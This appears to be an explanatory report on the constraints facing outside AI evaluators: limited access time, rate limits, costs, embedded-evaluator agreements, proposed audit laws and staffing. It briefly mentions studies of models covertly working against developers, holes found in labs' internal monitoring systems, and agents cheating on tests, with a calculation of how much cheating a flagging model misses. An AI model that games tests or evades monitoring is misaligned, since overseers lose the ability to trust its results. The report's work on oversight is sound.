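In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and that connection limited how much text the model could process in a given time.

The table gives rough estimates of how this affects a long test if the connection allows six million tokens an hour in total and each run needs 73.1 million, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy. The last column is the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate when every run fails.

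| Access | Complete runs | Success rate the model could still have |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks, shared equally by three testers | 13 | Up to 23% |
| Five days, one tester | 9 | Up to 30% |
| Five days, shared equally by three testers | 3 | Up to 56% |
| Two days, shared equally by three testers | 1 | Up to 79% |

The limit of six million tokens is invented. Under any limit low enough to slow the runs, a tester who hired ten more people would get no more runs, and a fourth organisation sharing the connection would leave fewer runs for the others. Only the developer can change the limit or the deadline.

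Short testing windows also make the staff shortage worse. A team that could read its records in three weeks needs about four times as many people to read them in five days, and the larger team then has less to do between releases.

Computing costs are harder to assess because they depend so much on the test. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, which any established evaluator can afford. At the same price per attempt, five attempts at each challenge in a suite the size of FrontierCyber, which has 226, would cost about $190,000 for each new model. Testers told Axios that larger security benchmarks were becoming prohibitively expensive.

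Developers can solve that problem by supplying the computing, but the evaluator then depends on them more. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from this.

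Chan's explanation fits the limits on time and connection speed better than the lack of a good benchmark. A company required to give evaluators access could also be required to give them enough time and a fast connection. But a benchmark of difficult, unpublished flaws would still be expensive to build, because good test questions are scarce whoever controls the model.

A developer can also withdraw access for good reasons, as Anthropic did when it paused outside cyber testing after its July incidents. Outside evaluators had to wait during the pause, however many staff they had.

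Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the British evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing should happen during training, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company developing it before release. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, since it happened during an internal evaluation. Earlier testing would also reduce the pressure in the last few days before release. But evaluators would need to return whenever a model changed substantially, and for most of that time they would be working on something the developer regards as a commercial secret.

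### Evaluators inside the developers

Such access was unusual until recently. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a series of informal pilots, without the formal arrangements and access commitments that METR thought were needed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessment as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them.

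In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

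Anthropic's employees may tell the six what they would tell a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't block METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified.

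UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR alone in the top tier. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic is also bringing in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. It is paying for their work itself, but says funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

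OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. thezvi, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces many of the terms:

| Assessor | Length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (a team of six) | Four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | – |
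| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | – | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work proceeds |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.)

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

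Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are temporary, and the assessors cannot see the company's internal messaging and can talk only to people OpenAI allows. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary White House accord of September. It also admits in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

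In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, CNBC reports. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may tell evaluators less.

Anthropic's terms are better for independent evaluators on paper, but redaction has already limited what the public learns from METR's work there. In November METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR acknowledged that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted" (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so readers can't check all the reasons for its conclusions.

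Team size is another limit. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Small teams can find problems. One METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and a pair from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, did much the same at OpenAI. But if one person can find several flaws in three weeks, there are probably more, which also supports Krell's view.

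METR couldn't repeat the Anthropic arrangement at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. With six people at each company, it would need 36, which is more than its whole staff in August.

None of these arrangements is mainly about cyber capability. Apollo and Transluce are studying alignment, while METR is studying misbehaviour and monitoring at OpenAI and has similar main interests at Anthropic. An evaluator inside a company could notice that a cyber test had used a poor scaffold, which outsiders could not tell from the published score. But a company that gives alignment researchers this access still needs exploit researchers to find out what its model can do to a hardened browser.

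### Which remedies address which limit

Audit laws would do the most to reduce outside testers' dependence on developers' goodwill. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, the government would license private bodies called "independent verification organisations" to test AI companies against safety criteria. California has passed two laws, one setting up a framework for such bodies and the other a register of AI auditors. A law could also guarantee a minimum testing period and a fast enough connection, which matter as much in practice as the right to test.

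Such laws would increase the demand for evaluators before they increased the supply. METR says its own evaluations are "not yet consistently run with the scale, reliability, and speed necessary" for a formal role in regulation. Painter thinks clear rules would encourage more people to leave AI companies for METR. That may well happen, but some of those people would come from the developers' own red teams, which would weaken the first round of testing. Licensed auditors might also start approving whatever they are shown if developers choose and pay them. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom devised the licensing scheme, considers government oversight essential for that reason.

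Secondments move experts to where they are needed but don't increase their number. In the United States, the government can borrow staff and share their cost with the employer, but the law that allows this excludes profit-making companies, so CAISI could borrow a researcher from a university but not from Anthropic. Agencies can also appoint private-sector experts under a separate arrangement, but not to do work that regular employees already do. This restriction is awkward for CAISI because its employees already test models.

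LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of experts who already have clearances and train together, like military reservists. It also suggests keeping contractors on retainer. LawAI designed these ideas for emergencies, but they would also suit pre-release testing, which needs many people for a few weeks and then far fewer. A reserve would eliminate most of the hiring delay. However, many reservists would work for developers, and OpenAI would be unlikely to want an Anthropic employee examining its unreleased model. The experts without such a conflict are the independent evaluators, who would already be busy with the same release.

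Few people can build ranges, and one like Zero Energy takes five months, so sharing them would avoid a lot of duplicated work. But a fault in a shared range affects every evaluator who uses it, as happened to Irregular's clients with one faulty scenario. A widely used range is also more likely to leak into training data. An expert still has to check a shared range before each new use, because the software goes out of date and stronger models find routes that earlier ones missed.

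Training would increase the number of evaluators, though experienced ones would have to give up time to teach. Trainees could practise with open-weight models on ranges that testers no longer need, and read records that experts have already graded. After some months they could probably check set-ups, restart failed runs and pick out suspicious records. Judging whether an exploit would work against the official release of a browser takes much longer to learn, and is the skill most needed for the hardest tests.

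AI could take over some of the reading. Suppose testers have 355 records that each take a person half an hour to check, and the agent cheated in 50 of them. Reading everything would take about 178 hours. If a model flags 71 records, including 45 of the 50 with cheating, people can read those and a random sample of 50 others in about 60 hours. But five cases of cheating remain among the 284 unflagged records, and the sample has only a 62% chance of including any of them. An expert who finds one must then work out why the model missed it and whether it missed others of the same kind.

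Models can also correct experts. Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* that people who build benchmarks used to get questions from undergraduates, then from doctoral students, and now need leading specialists. He says models have repeatedly caught small mistakes made by these specialists. In a hacking test, a model could look for tasks that are impossible or have a shortcut before anyone pays to run them.

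Designing a useful test seems to be much harder for AI models. One task in METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was for models to propose new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. They were judging attempts at their own job, and the task covered AI evaluations in general, not cyber tests in particular. But a good cyber test needs the same kind of judgement, since its designer must decide which attack matters, what a fair target looks like and what a failure would mean.
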